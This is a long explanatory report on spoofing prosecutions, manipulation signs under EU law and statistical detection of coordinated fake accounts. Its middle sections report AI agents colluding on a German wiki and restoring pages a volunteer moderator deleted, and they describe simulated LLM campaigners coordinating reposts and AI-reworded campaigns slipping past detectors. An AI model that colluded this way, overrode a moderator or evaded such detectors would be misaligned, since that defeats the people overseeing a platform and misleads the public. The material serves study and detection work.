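In November 2015, a Chicago jury convicted futures trader Michael Coscia in the first criminal trial under the 2010 ban on spoofing. The federal appeals court in Chicago upheld the conviction in *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), and Judge Kenneth Ripple's opinion describes one round of Coscia's copper trading.

Coscia's software offered to sell five copper contracts at $3.2755 a pound, slightly above the market price. It then placed much larger bids at $3.2740, $3.2745 and $3.2750. The apparent demand raised the price, and the five contracts sold. The software then did the reverse, bidding for five contracts at $3.2750 and offering 184 at $3.2770 and $3.2765, so that copper seemed plentiful. Once it had bought the five contracts, it cancelled the large orders. The round took about two-thirds of a second and earned $62.50, based on a standard contract of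 25,000 pounds. Over about ten weeks in 2011, Coscia repeated the scheme tens of thousands of times and made $1.4 million.

Cancelling orders proves little by itself because, as Coscia pointed out, high-speed traders cancel 98 per cent of theirs. Prosecutors had to show that he meant to cancel the large orders when he placed them, and they relied heavily on comparisons.

| Measure | Coscia | Comparison |
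|---|---|---|
| Large orders filled, Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 0.08% | 35.61% of his own small orders |
| Large orders filled, Intercontinental Exchange | 0.5% | About 52% of his own small orders |
| Large orders left open for more than a second | 0.57% | 65% for other high-speed traders |
| Average order as a share of average trade | 1,592% | 91% to 264% for other traders |

The comparison with Coscia's own small orders is the most persuasive because it rules out many innocent explanations. A nervous trader would cancel small orders too. Large orders are harder to fill, but on the Chicago exchange his small orders were about 445 times as likely to trade as his large ones. A compliance director at the other exchange testified that most traders use roughly one order size and therefore have one cancellation rate.

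The figures also matched the design of the software. Its programmer, Jeremiah Park, testified that Coscia had wanted something that would act "like a decoy" and "pump" the market. The software cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually some milliseconds, or once the small order had traded in full. It also cancelled them if anyone accepted part of a large order. That last condition is especially revealing because someone who really wanted to sell 184 contracts would not withdraw the offer when a buyer appeared.

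Coscia argued that his orders were real because other traders could accept them, and some did. The court replied that the question was his intent when he placed them. It contrasted his orders with a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell once the price reaches a certain level, which the trader wants carried out if that happens. The court wrote that no single piece of evidence necessarily proved spoofing, but that a rational jury could easily infer it from all the evidence together. It did not have to decide whether the trading figures would have been enough without Park's testimony.

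### The acquittal of Andre Flotron

In 2018 prosecutors in Connecticut relied more heavily on trading patterns and lost their case against Andre Flotron, who had traded precious metals for the Swiss bank UBS for nearly 30 years. *Breaking Down The 2nd Criminal Spoofing Trial* (Histed, Martinez and Bond, 2018) reports that they presented several hundred occasions on which, they said, he had placed a small order and a much larger one on the opposite side, then cancelled the larger one seconds later. "The pattern speaks for itself," a prosecutor told the jury. Flotron's lawyer called the case "prosecution by statistics" and said the government had picked a few hundred trades out of hundreds of thousands.

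A defence expert found that Mike Chan, a former colleague who testified against Flotron in return for a promise not to prosecute, had cancelled large orders at twice Flotron's rate. The prosecutor answered that even a bank robber sometimes walks into a bank without robbing it.

The jury acquitted Flotron after a few hours, but the verdict doesn't clearly show whether trading patterns can prove intent. The only remaining charge was conspiracy to commit fraud, because the individual spoofing charges belonged in a court in Illinois. According to Flotron's lawyer, neither of the former colleagues who testified described an agreement with Flotron to commit fraud. The jurors did not explain their verdict. Even so, Histed and colleagues highly doubt that the government can win a trial on statistics and trading patterns alone. Histed had supervised the Coscia investigation as a prosecutor before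 joining a private law firm.

The defence's complaint about selection has a sound basis. Suppose an honest trader places 200,000 orders over several years and, once in every 500, changes his mind in a way that resembles spoofing. A prosecutor who searched his records would find 400 suspicious sequences. The prosecutor also needs to know how many such sequences an honest trader would produce. In Coscia's trial, the comparison with other traders gave the jury a fair idea of this.

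Pattern evidence is weaker still against someone who only supplied the tools. In 2019 prosecutors tried Jitesh Thakkar, whose company had written trading software for a spoofer in London. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the judge dismissed the conspiracy charge for lack of evidence of an agreement between the two men. The jury split 10 to 2 in Thakkar's favour on the spoofing charges, and the Justice Department dropped the case. Order records can show what a trader did with a program, but not what its programmer expected the trader to do. Pattern evidence would be similarly limited against the developer of an AI model that someone else used to run a swarm.

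### Warning signs in European law

European regulators can often act without proving intent, but they still have to decide which orders to examine more closely. Annex I of the Market Abuse Regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2014), lists nine signs of possible manipulation for firms and regulators to consider. The right-hand column below gives a possible social-network equivalent for each.

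| Sign in Annex I | Possible online equivalent |
|---|---|
| Someone's orders or trades make up a large share of the day's volume, especially if the price moves | One group supplies most of the day's posts on a topic |
| Someone with a large position moves the price by trading | Accounts linked to an interested company push a topic up the trending list |
| Trades leave the real ownership unchanged | Accounts under one controller like and answer one another |
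| Someone quickly reverses a position, on a scale that is large for the market | Accounts take up a cause together and drop it together |
| Orders or trades cluster in a short period, and the price change then reverses | A burst of posts makes a topic trend, then stops |
| Orders change the best price or the visible order book, then disappear before anyone fills them | Accounts delete their posts once the topic has trended |
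| Orders or trades come around the time when someone calculates a reference price | Posts arrive just before the network updates its trending list |
| The trader or an associate spreads false or misleading information before or after trading | The operator plants a false article, which the accounts then share |
| The trader or an associate publishes wrong or biased investment advice before or after trading | A paid expert endorses the claim that the accounts are promoting |

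The list is not exhaustive, and none of the signs necessarily amounts to manipulation by itself. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/522* (2016) links the signs to named practices. For layering and spoofing, it lists a high ratio of cancelled orders, and for wash trades, a transaction that a few parties repeat unusually often.

These signs are useful as reasons to ask questions, because an honest explanation is often possible, especially for the online versions. Football supporters, for example, post in a burst on match day and then stop.

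### How researchers find coordinated accounts

An account in a coordinated network may look normal by itself, so researchers compare accounts with each other. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020) describes a method that links accounts whose behaviour is unexpectedly similar. An analyst scores each pair of accounts on how often they share the same links, post the same text or act at nearly the same moment. The analyst then connects the highest-scoring pairs into a network and looks for tight clusters.

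The analyst must decide how high a similarity score is suspicious. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) uses a collection of tweets about Britain's 2019 general election. Earlier researchers had labelled accounts in it as coordinated if a similarity score in the top 1 per cent connected them. That rule would label some accounts as coordinated even if none were, because some scores always fall in the top 1 per cent.

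A null model gives a better threshold by simulating what the accounts would have done if they had acted independently. The analyst randomly shuffles the records, for instance by changing which accounts shared which links, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the proportion of shuffles in which two accounts look at least as similar as they do in the real records. A very small p-value means chance is a poor explanation for the similarity.

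Suppose 100 links about the tap water are circulating and each account shares ten of them. Two accounts that chose at random would have one link in common on average, and the probability of six or more is about 1 in 31,000. An overlap of six would therefore be strong evidence against two accounts that an investigator already suspected. But the 5,200 accounts in the tap-water example form about 13.5 million pairs, so chance alone would produce about 430 pairs with that much overlap. An investigator who searches all the pairs needs a much stricter threshold, as does a prosecutor who searches a trader's whole career.

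Accounts also resemble one another for ordinary reasons. Two October 2026 papers try to allow for this. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (2026) notes that it is unsurprising for two accounts to share similar content when that content is very popular. The method combines several kinds of evidence, since similar hashtags and similar reposts may each look harmless alone but suspicious together.

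In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (2026), a shuffle based only on each account's usual posting hours makes people look coordinated if they all react quickly to the same post. Another shuffle instead draws each account's times from the times when everybody acted on that post. Under the second test, 500 residents who responded within minutes to an announcement from the water company would probably look normal.

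Even a perfect test of this kind would show only coordination. Di Marco and colleagues distinguish coordination from coordinated inauthentic behaviour, and say that the election data cannot establish whether the accounts were authentic. The 5,000 union members who posted the same paragraph on the same morning would fail any test of independence, although all of them are real people.

### The AI agents on a German wiki

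In September 2026 a group called the Nightingale Collective reported that thousands of AI agents had been using a small German wiki as a message board. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI models doing web research. They posted about 18,000 times in six weeks, mostly to pass one another answers, while a volunteer moderator spent weeks deleting their posts. The published logs let researchers test detection methods on agents that had evidently cooperated, though the agents were not trying to persuade the public of anything.

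*Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) tested whether pairs of edits made to the same page close together in time came from different agents more often than chance would predict. The first analysis suggested that they did, with a p-value of about 0.0005. This result was invalid because the program had already discarded every pair in which one agent made both edits. All 2,286,667 remaining pairs therefore involved different agents, and no random shuffle could produce a higher proportion.

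Murtuza found three more pitfalls:

- **Single labels.** The program gave each edit only one label, so common kinds of behaviour hid rarer ones. A list of ordinary words such as "message" and "reply" also found only 33 communications between agents. A list based on words the agents really used, such as "relay", found 4,320.
- **Lost records.** The program filtered out less active agents too early, misread some times and failed to match page names that two files wrote differently. Evidence of how agents responded to deletions disappeared as a result.
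- **Busy pages.** Many agents edited a few general pages, such as the front page, whether or not they were cooperating. Including eight such pages raised the number of pairs from 27,162 to 556,513.

In the corrected test, different agents made the two edits in 88.55 per cent of pairs. This high figure is not a sign of coordination, because random shuffling produced an even higher one, since two edits picked at random from 606 agents seldom belong to the same agent. The agents tended to work on their own pages in long sessions. The difference from chance was again highly significant (p ≈ 0.001), but in the opposite direction from the first result.

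Yet the agents did cooperate. Nearly a third of all edits contained the kind of messages they used to communicate, and 53 agents restored pages that the moderator had deleted. The overall statistic did not reveal this cooperation, though anyone could see it by reading the posts. Murtuza warns that a test of this kind has limited power with so many agents. A court that saw only the first p-value could not have spotted the error, so the defence in such a case should receive the data and code as well as the expert's conclusion.

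### Campaigns hidden among real Telegram channels

Researchers seldom know how many campaigns their detectors miss, because nobody has a complete list of the fake accounts on a real network. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) dealt with this by adding AI-written campaigns to a copy of real messages from up to 195 Telegram channels that covered the conflicts in Gaza and Iran. They posted nothing to Telegram. A typical campaign had ten invented channels that mixed ordinary posts with posts pushing a made-up story.

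The traditional detectors were easy to avoid. A search for identical text found copied messages perfectly, but did no better than guessing once each channel reworded them. A search for simultaneous posting worked when the channels posted within five minutes of one another and failed when they spread their posts over six hours. A search for shared links was useless against campaigns without links. An operator with an AI model can make all these changes at almost no cost.

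A detector that compared the meaning of posts, even across languages, did much better. It easily found every campaign whose channels pushed the story four times a day. But when the channels pushed a vaguer story only once a day, the ten channels it ranked most suspicious included, on average, at most one from the campaign.

The detector could catch more of the quiet campaigns only by flagging more innocent channels. To find 80 per cent of the channels in the hardest campaign, it wrongly flagged 16.6 per cent of ordinary ones. Those errors included 27 per cent of channels aligned with Iran, 2 per cent of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. By contrast, during the June 2025 war between Iran and Israel, a detector based on shared wording wrongly flagged five of only eight Israeli channels and 8 per cent of the Palestinian and Arab ones. A biased official could get a convenient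 result by choosing one detector over the other.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also ran campaigns inside a simulated Telegram, where an AI model also wrote the ordinary channels' posts. Every detector failed, mainly because the simulated channels resembled one another about 40 times as much as real ones did. Posts on real networks may also become more alike if many people write them with the same few models. Some of the simulated channels picked up the campaign's story and repeated it in their own words, and a detector then flagged several of them. A resident who believed the fake neighbours and passed on the warning could likewise look like a conspirator.

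### Agents that coordinate without detailed direction

Coscia's trading pattern was good evidence of his intent because he had asked for a program that behaved that way. AI agents can produce a coordinated pattern that nobody planned in detail. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated a social network of AI agents, with 40 ordinary users and 10 campaigners. The campaigners were told to promote a political candidate and a hashtag, but not how to work together. They did not know who their teammates were in one version, had a list of them in a second, and in a third also met every five rounds to agree on tactics.

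Even without the list, 82 per cent of the campaigners' reposts were of one another's messages, compared with 96 per cent with the list and 94 per cent with the meetings. Knowing their teammates' names therefore had about the same effect as planning together. Agents with the list said they reposted messages to support a teammate or because the messages were already popular. The researchers ran each version only three times, and the agents had no reason to hide. Agents told to avoid detection might leave patterns that are much harder to detect.

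The operator of such a group could truthfully deny having told the agents to repost one another. The denial would matter little under the draft definition of manipulation, which depends on who controlled the accounts and what impression they gave. The list of teammates would be useful evidence of control. The wiki agents are a harder case, because their developers apparently never intended them to cooperate. Their posts are evidence that the agents worked together, but not that any person planned it.

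### Why most flagged accounts may be innocent

Suppose a network has one million accounts, of which 10,000, or 1 per cent, are coordinated. A detector catches 90 per cent of the coordinated accounts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It therefore flags 9,000 coordinated accounts and 9,900 innocent ones. The detector is right about nearly 99 per cent of all accounts, yet more than half of those it flags are innocent.

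A 1 per cent error rate may also be optimistic. If the detector performed as the one in TeleTwin did against the hardest campaign, it would flag 8,000 coordinated accounts and about 164,000 innocent ones.

A second test would help a great deal if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. Applied to the 18,900 accounts in the first example, with the same error rates, it would leave 8,100 coordinated accounts and only 99 innocent ones. In practice the mistakes overlap. The union members would fail both a test of wording and a test of timing because they agreed to post the same thing together. Investigators would learn more from a different kind of evidence, such as a payment or a device that several accounts share. Coscia's prosecutors, for example, had Park's testimony as well as the order data.

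The harm from these errors depends on what happens to the flagged accounts. If the network gives those accounts' posts less weight in its trending list, 9,900 innocent people lose a little influence and most will never notice. Closing their accounts would be much worse, and prosecuting anyone on this evidence alone would be indefensible. Pattern evidence is therefore much more useful for supervision than for proving an offence.

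### What orders reveal that posts do not

Finance has better records than social networks do, since exchanges time-stamp every order and the audit trail ties it to a customer. In the Coscia and Flotron trials, both sides used data from the same exchange group, so Flotron's expert could answer the prosecution's charts with his own. To mount a similar defense, someone accused of running fake accounts would need the network's records on thousands of other users, and most networks do not know who those users are.

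An order also has an outcome, since it either trades or disappears. A spoofer can vary the size and timing of the decoys, but has to cancel them before they trade, and the genuine order has to trade for the spoofer to profit. The cancellations and the trade will show up in the data however sophisticated the software is.

Nothing that happens to a post after publication reveals whether its author meant it. Investigators also cannot rely on the repeated wording and timing that exposed older networks, because AI agents can vary both. The 5,000 accounts need to share only the claim about the water, which sincere believers also share.

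Common control is harder to disguise, because somebody has to obtain the accounts, connect them to the internet, and pay for the computers that run the agents. The TruHeight founder who told a contractor to use different internet addresses evidently understood that shared addresses could reveal common control. A social network can look for shared devices and addresses, and an AI company can check its own customers, but an operator who downloads a model and buys accounts from several sellers would leave much less for either to find.

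## The enforcement record in finance and online

For decades, American regulators won hardly any price manipulation cases in court, even though they had exchange records. In 1991 the lawyer Jerry Markham called futures manipulation "the unprosecutable crime" in the title of a *Yale Journal on Regulation* article. Prosecutors had repeatedly failed to meet the four-part test because defendants could usually offer an ordinary market reason for the price.

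Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, said in 2010 that the agency had won only one contested manipulation case in 35 years. That case was against Anthony DiPlacido, who had pushed the closing prices of electricity futures in 1998 for a customer whose options depended on them. An appeals court upheld the ruling against him in 2009, eleven years after the trades. Over the same period, the agency collected a good deal of money in settlements, which did not require it to prove its cases in court.

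### After the spoofing ban

The 2010 ban on spoofing changed this, starting with Coscia's conviction in 2015. In April of that year, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded futures on the S&P 500 share index from his parents' house in west London. According to the American authorities, his program kept large sell orders a few price steps above the best offer and moved them whenever the market moved. Other traders saw what looked like heavy selling but could hardly ever trade against the orders. On 6 May 2010 these orders were worth about $170 million to $200 million, at least a fifth of the visible sell orders for that contract. That afternoon American share prices fell by about 9 per cent and recovered most of the loss within minutes, in what traders call the flash crash.

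It is doubtful that Sarao caused the crash. In 2010 the SEC and the CFTC attributed it largely to one fund's automated sale of 75,000 contracts. Under the four-part test, Sarao and the government could have argued for years over how much of the fall he caused. A spoofing charge avoided that argument, but the ban on spoofing took effect only in 2011, so prosecutors had to base the charge on his later trading. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud (fraud committed by electronic communication) and admitted gains of at least $12.8 million. He cooperated with prosecutors, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention.

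The largest penalty came that September, when JPMorgan agreed to pay $920 million. Its traders had placed hundreds of thousands of sham orders in precious metals and US Treasury markets over about eight years. The sum included a fine of $436 million, $312 million to compensate other traders and $172 million in surrendered profits. JPMorgan earned about $29 billion that year, so this was less than two weeks' profit. A Chicago jury convicted two of the traders, Gregg Smith and Michael Nowak, in 2022, and both received prison sentences. The CFTC's civil case against them ended only this year. BrokersView reports that Smith must pay $200,000 and accept a three-year trading ban.

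### How many cases the regulators bring

Manipulation makes up a small part of the regulators' work. National Law Review's *Key Takeaways from the SEC Division of Enforcement's FY2025 Results* (2026) counts 16 manipulation cases among the SEC's 456 actions in the year to September 2025, or 4 per cent. The SEC brought 84 actions over late company filings.

| Agency and period | Enforcement actions | Money ordered |
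|---|---|---|
| SEC, year to September 2024 | 583 | $8.2 billion |
| SEC, year to September 2025 | 456 | $17.9 billion, or $2.7 billion as adjusted |
| SEC, year to September 2026 | 348 | $1.1 billion |
| CFTC, year to September 2019 | 69 | $1.3 billion |
| CFTC, year to September 2024 | 58 | $17.1 billion |
| CFTC, calendar 2025 | 10 | No annual total by early 2026 |

The SEC figures come from WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). The CFTC figures come from Abdel-Qader's *CFTC Charges $1.3 Billion in Regulatory Penalties in 2019* (2019), CLS Blue Sky Blog's *CFTC Releases Enforcement Results for FY 2024*, and Payne and Newman's *How CFTC Enforcement Shifted In 2025 And What's Next* (2025).

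The agencies' monetary totals are a poor measure of manipulation enforcement. The SEC's adjusted figure for 2025 leaves out the judgments in an $8 billion Ponzi scheme and sums that defendants had already paid in other cases. The CFTC's record total in 2024 came mostly from cryptocurrency cases.

The fall in the number of cases probably reflects changes at the agencies more than changes in traders' behavior. The SEC and CFTC both have new leaders who say they want fewer technical cases and more about fraud and manipulation. Paul Weiss' *CFTC Enforcement 2025 Year in Review* reports that the CFTC disposed of about half of its open matters, several hundred in all, by May 2025. Six of its ten new actions that year came from a drive to clear a backlog of compliance cases, and only the other four concerned fraud. WilmerHale expects the SEC's new Office of Super Intelligence and Analytics, which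 uses AI, to spot anomalies earlier, which could increase the number of SEC cases again.

European figures are harder to compare. The European Securities and Markets Authority counted more than 970 penalties and other measures by national regulators in 2024, under all the financial laws it tracks, with fines of about €100 million. The Market Abuse Regulation accounted for a large share, but it covers insider dealing and late disclosure by companies as well as manipulation.

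### How much manipulation goes undetected

In a 2006 study in the *Journal of Business*, Rajesh Aggarwal and Guojun Wu collected 142 manipulation cases from SEC announcements between 1990 and 2001. Nearly half involved shares that traded outside the main exchanges, in small markets with few buyers and sellers. Most of the accused were insiders, brokers, large shareholders or others likely to know more than the public. Prices typically rose during the scheme and fell afterwards. But the sample includes only people the SEC caught, so it presumably misses the most skilful manipulators.

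Carole Comerton-Forde and Tālis Putniņš tried to correct for this in a 2014 study in the *Review of Finance* of closing-price manipulation on American and Canadian exchanges. They jointly estimated the probability that someone had manipulated a given closing price and the probability that the authorities had caught it if so. For example, suppose two groups of shares are equally tempting to manipulate, but regulators watch the first twice as closely and find ten cases there and five in the second. The second group probably contains at least five more cases that nobody found.

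They estimated that manipulators had distorted about 1 per cent of closing prices, and that about 300 instances went unprosecuted for each one prosecuted. A market with 3,000 shares and 250 trading days has 750,000 closing prices a year. On these estimates, manipulators would distort about 7,500 of them and the authorities would prosecute about 25 cases. The estimates depend on choosing the right factors to explain temptation and detection, and they cover only one technique. But even if the ratio were 30 to one, most manipulation of closing prices would go unpunished on exchanges that record every trade.

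Nobody seems to have made a comparable estimate for fake accounts. If a social network reported removing 100 campaigns last year and 50 this year, outsiders could not tell whether there were fewer campaigns or fewer investigators. If networks had to publish how many staff they assign to the search, and which languages and topics they cover, researchers could at least attempt the same calculation.

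### The rulings of 2025

Three court decisions in 2025 overturned convictions that prosecutors had won with broader theories of fraud. The best known concerned Avraham Eisenberg. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* explains how he emptied the exchange Mango Markets. He opened two accounts, one that would gain if the token MNGO rose and one that would gain if it fell. He then bought MNGO heavily on three other exchanges. The price rose, and he borrowed against the inflated value of the first account. When he sold the tokens, the price fell, and he borrowed against the second account too.

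A jury convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. In May 2025 the trial judge acquitted him of wire fraud because he had made no false statement. Mango had no rule against manipulation and did not formally require borrowers to repay. The judge agreed that Eisenberg had manipulated the price, but threw out the other two convictions because New York was the wrong place to try him, since neither he nor the exchanges had been there.

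A case about fake crowds would raise both problems. An operator in one state might use accounts on a social network based in a second to mislead a town in a third, so legislators would need to specify which courts can hear the case. If the network's rules clearly ban undisclosed fake accounts, a prosecutor would have a much better argument that opening 5,000 of them was a false statement.

The other two decisions were about wire fraud. Mark Johnson, a former head of currency trading at an international bank, had served a two-year sentence after his desk bought pounds ahead of a client's large order, which pushed up the price the client paid. An appeals court reversed his conviction because the Supreme Court had since rejected its main theory, that depriving someone of information about a deal counts as taking property. The same court set aside the conviction of Nathaniel Chastain, who bought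 digital collectibles before his employer featured them on its website, holding that confidential information counts as property only if it has commercial value to the company. In a fourth case, which was not about manipulation, a judge dismissed a CFTC fraud complaint because of the agency's "willful and bad faith conduct", as Payne and Newman report.

WilmerHale thinks courts have become reluctant to accept novel theories, but expects them to keep supporting prosecutions for spoofing. Enforcement so far in 2026 has borne this out. In May the CFTC settled with a trader it had accused of spoofing Treasury futures (Price, 2026, *CFTC Fines Trader $200K For Treasury Futures Spoofing*). In June a hedge fund's founder was facing prison for the same offence (Appel, 2026, *Hedge fund founder faces five years in prison for extensive market spoofing*).

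Regulators have also won a case over social media posts. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes Steven Gallagher, who urged his many Twitter followers to buy more than 30 obscure shares while he was secretly selling them. He made over $2.6 million, and in September 2025 a jury found him liable for fraud and manipulative trading. The SEC could compare his posts with his sales, but the tap-water operator would leave no such evidence.

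### What authorities have done about fake accounts

In July 2024 the Justice Department (2024) announced that it had searched 968 X accounts and seized two internet domains belonging to a Russian bot farm. The Russian state broadcaster RT had developed the software, and Russia's security service, the FSB, ran the operation. The operators used AI to help create the profiles, many of which posed as Americans, and registered the accounts with email addresses on the two domains. American, Canadian and Dutch agencies published details of the software so that other platforms could look for it, and X suspended the remaining accounts.

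The Justice Department relied on sanctions law, which barred the FSB from using American domains, and on money laundering law, which covered the payments for them. It did not argue that creating 968 fictitious people was a crime, and it announced no arrests. Neither law would have applied to a domestic campaign group that bought the same domains and opened the same accounts.

In 2021, New York dealt with a domestic case of mass fake comments without any special law. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission had invited public comments on its plan to repeal the net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some websites over others. It received more than 22 million, and the state's attorney general found that nearly 18 million were fake. Marketing companies working for a campaign funded by the broadband industry had submitted about 8.5 million, mostly under real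 people's names and without their consent. A 19-year-old student had used software and invented names to send another 7.7 million supporting the rules.

Three of the marketing companies paid a total of $4.4 million in settlements, which did not cover the student. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies had known about the fabrication. The student's conduct is closer to the tap-water operator's because he did not use real people's names, whereas the marketing companies misused the identities of people who could complain.

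Commercial fakery has led to some penalties, but not many. In 2019 the FTC settled its first case over the sale of fake followers, against Devumi, which had filled more than 58,000 orders for them on Twitter alone. The judgment was for $2.5 million, but the owner had to pay only $250,000. The fake-influence section of the FTC's 2024 rule has apparently led to no cases.

Private companies do much more. Facebook removes hundreds of millions of fake accounts in a typical quarter, mostly spam accounts that it catches soon after registration. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks in about 20 months, including scammers, hackers and influence operations. Removals are fast and don't require proof beyond reasonable doubt. But they penalize the operator only lightly, while a spoofer can lose the right to trade as well as the profits.

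### The closure of US monitoring bodies

The American government lost much of its capacity to trace foreign influence campaigns in 2025. That February, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and told prosecutors to limit criminal charges under the main law on foreign agents to conduct resembling traditional espionage. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency put staff who had worked on election disinformation on leave. In April, the State Department closed the office that had succeeded its Global Engagement Center, which had tracked foreign propaganda. In August, the director of national intelligence announced plans to dismantle the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which had coordinated the intelligence agencies' work on foreign influence.

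The administration said that these bodies had helped suppress Americans' lawful speech. Whether or not that is right, the closures show how fragile this kind of supervision is. A new administration also changed priorities at the SEC and the CFTC, but it kept both agencies, the exchanges' surveillance departments and brokers' record-keeping duties. Congress had put most of that system into law, whereas the bodies that tracked foreign influence were newer and officials could close several of them by memo. Some capacity evidently survives, since US officials described the Iranian and Chinese campaigns this September.

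### Operators abroad and models anyone can download

Sarao was in London, but he had to trade through a broker on a Chicago exchange, and the authorities could freeze his money and have him extradited. Countries normally extradite people only for conduct that is a crime in both places. Sarao's lawyers argued that his conduct was not a crime in England, but a London judge disagreed in 2016. If the United States made it an offence to fake a crowd, it would face the same question each time it asked another country to extradite an operator. Britain could probably not hand over someone who had acted without any link to a foreign power, because the British offence requires such a link.

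Treaties don't help when the operator works for a hostile government. In 2018 prosecutors charged 13 Russians and three companies over fake accounts that the Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg firm, ran around the time of the 2016 US election. None of the individuals came to court. One of the companies, Concord Management, sent American lawyers, who demanded to see the government's evidence. The Justice Department dropped the charges against Concord in March 2020, weeks before the trial. It reasoned that a company with no presence in the United States risked no real punishment, while the case could reveal how investigators worked.

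Securities regulators have a partial answer: they can act on the market instead of the person. The SEC (2026) reports that in the past year it suspended trading 13 times over suspected manipulation of the shares of Asia-based companies. In the first such orders, in autumn 2025, it cited recommendations by unknown people on social media. It didn't have to find those people before suspending trading. A social network could similarly take a topic off its trending list while it checks the accounts. A pause of a few hours would do little harm if the topic were trivial, but it could be serious if the topic were a true warning about unsafe water. The network should therefore pause the ranking and leave the posts up.

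No model supplier can cut off operators who use openly downloadable models, as the Iranian and Chinese operators did. They still have to buy accounts, telephone numbers, domains and internet connections, and the Russian bot farm lost its email system when it lost its domains. But there are many sellers of these services, and many are in countries that will not cooperate.

### Narrow rules and complete records

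Regulators have done best with rules that describe a specific act, such as spoofing, in markets with a record of every instance. They have done worst where they had to prove what a price should have been or persuade a court to extend fraud law. The wording of the spoofing ban only partly explains its success, because trading moved from the exchange floor to computers at about the same time and Congress created a financial reward for whistleblowers in 2010.

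Sarao's case shows how these causes worked together. The authorities had missed him for years when a private trader, studying recorded order data from the day of the flash crash, noticed a strange pattern of sell orders and reported it. The trader had the data because the exchange sold it to outsiders. The ban then gave prosecutors a charge that fitted the pattern.

A law against inventing people would be narrowly worded, but on most social networks enforcers would lack the records they need. On its own, it would probably lead to a few cases against careless domestic companies like TruHeight's owners, while Iranian agents and skilled local operators carried on. Legislators who want it to do more should first require networks to keep the data that links accounts to one another and to let outsiders examine it under supervision.

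They could also begin where complete records already exist. The net neutrality comments were in a public file with names attached, so investigators could ask people whether they had written them. The same is true of petitions and responses to government consultations, where an official body counts the names or responses and can check a sample. A law against inventing signatories in these settings would be easier to enforce than one that covered every argument on the internet, and would interfere much less with ordinary conversation.

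## Free speech and the policing of persuasion

An American law against faking public opinion would have to be compatible with the First Amendment's protection of speech. The First Amendment is seldom an obstacle to securities law. In 1978 the Supreme Court listed the exchange of information about securities among the kinds of communication that governments regulate without violating the First Amendment. The Constitution does not protect a trader who lies about a company to sell its shares, but it usually protects a candidate who lies about crime rates.

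### Why words about shares get less protection

When a rule depends on what people say, American courts normally apply strict scrutiny. The government must show that the rule serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary, and few rules pass. Fraud, defamation and a few other categories of speech get little or no protection. Advertising gets some protection, but a government may ban misleading advertisements.

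In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court considered whether the government may punish a lie simply for being false. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, had told a public meeting that he was a retired marine who held the Medal of Honor. He had never served, and federal law made it a crime to lie about military medals. The Court struck the law down by six votes to three. Four of the six said that a statement does not lose protection merely because it is false, and that the government could have exposed such liars by publishing a list of medal recipients. They accepted that governments may punish lies told to commit fraud or obtain something valuable. The other two would have accepted a narrower law, and in 2013 Congress passed one, limiting the offence to lying about medals to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit.

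In 2003 the Court let Illinois sue fundraisers who told donors that much of each gift would go to Vietnam veterans and then kept 85 per cent, so fraud law can cover causes as well as products. But the tap-water operator takes nothing from the residents who believe the 5,000 accounts.

Henricksen (2025), in *The Price of Disinformation*, argues that the legal concept of fraud covers deceptions aimed at particular people but mostly ignores those aimed at the public, even though deceptive campaigns about tobacco and opioids helped cause enormous numbers of deaths. He accepts that people have a right to be wrong, and wants any new rule to cover only narrow categories of deliberate lies. That leaves open which lies to the public are close enough to fraud to be regulated.

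### The Andrew Left case

Andrew Left's conviction in June 2026 shows how far American law already goes in policing speech about shares. Left published short, aggressive commentary as Citron Research on a website and Twitter, and often appeared on business television. He was best known as a short seller, though he sometimes recommended buying shares. He had made his name with early warnings about the Chinese property developer Evergrande and the drug company Valeant.

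Prosecutors said Left repeatedly chose a company, often one popular with small investors, and bet on its shares rising or falling. They said he then published his opinion, usually with a target price, and closed most of the bet within hours or even minutes. By their account, he made at least $21 million this way between 2018 and 2023.

The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Founder of Citron Research Found Guilty of Scheming to Manipulate Stock Market* describes a trade from November 2018. Left, Citron's founder, asked a fund manager, "Do you want to make some fast money", and suggested putting together a case that Nvidia's shares had fallen too far. He bought options that would pay off if the price rose within three days, then announced on Twitter that Citron was buying Nvidia, which was trading at about $144, and that it would reach $165 before it fell to $120. Less than two hours later he sold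 everything he had bought before the tweet, at about $150, for a profit of at least $960,000. The next day the price fell back to $144.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *First Superseding Indictment* (2026) describes the same method in reverse. In August 2018 Left bet against the cannabis company Cronos and published a target of $3.50 when the shares cost about $11.50. He began closing the bet 24 minutes later and had closed more than 60 per cent of it by the end of the day.

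The government did not have to prove that Left was wrong about Nvidia or Cronos. According to Fenwick's *Criminal Conviction of Activist Short Seller Andrew Left Signals New Era* (2026), its case did not depend on his reports being false, and regulators later pursued some of his targets for fraud. Someone who followed every recommendation in the 2024 indictment and held the positions would also have beaten the S&P 500, earning 318 per cent before borrowing fees against about 86 per cent for the index, according to an analysis by Sherwood cited in Institutional Investor.

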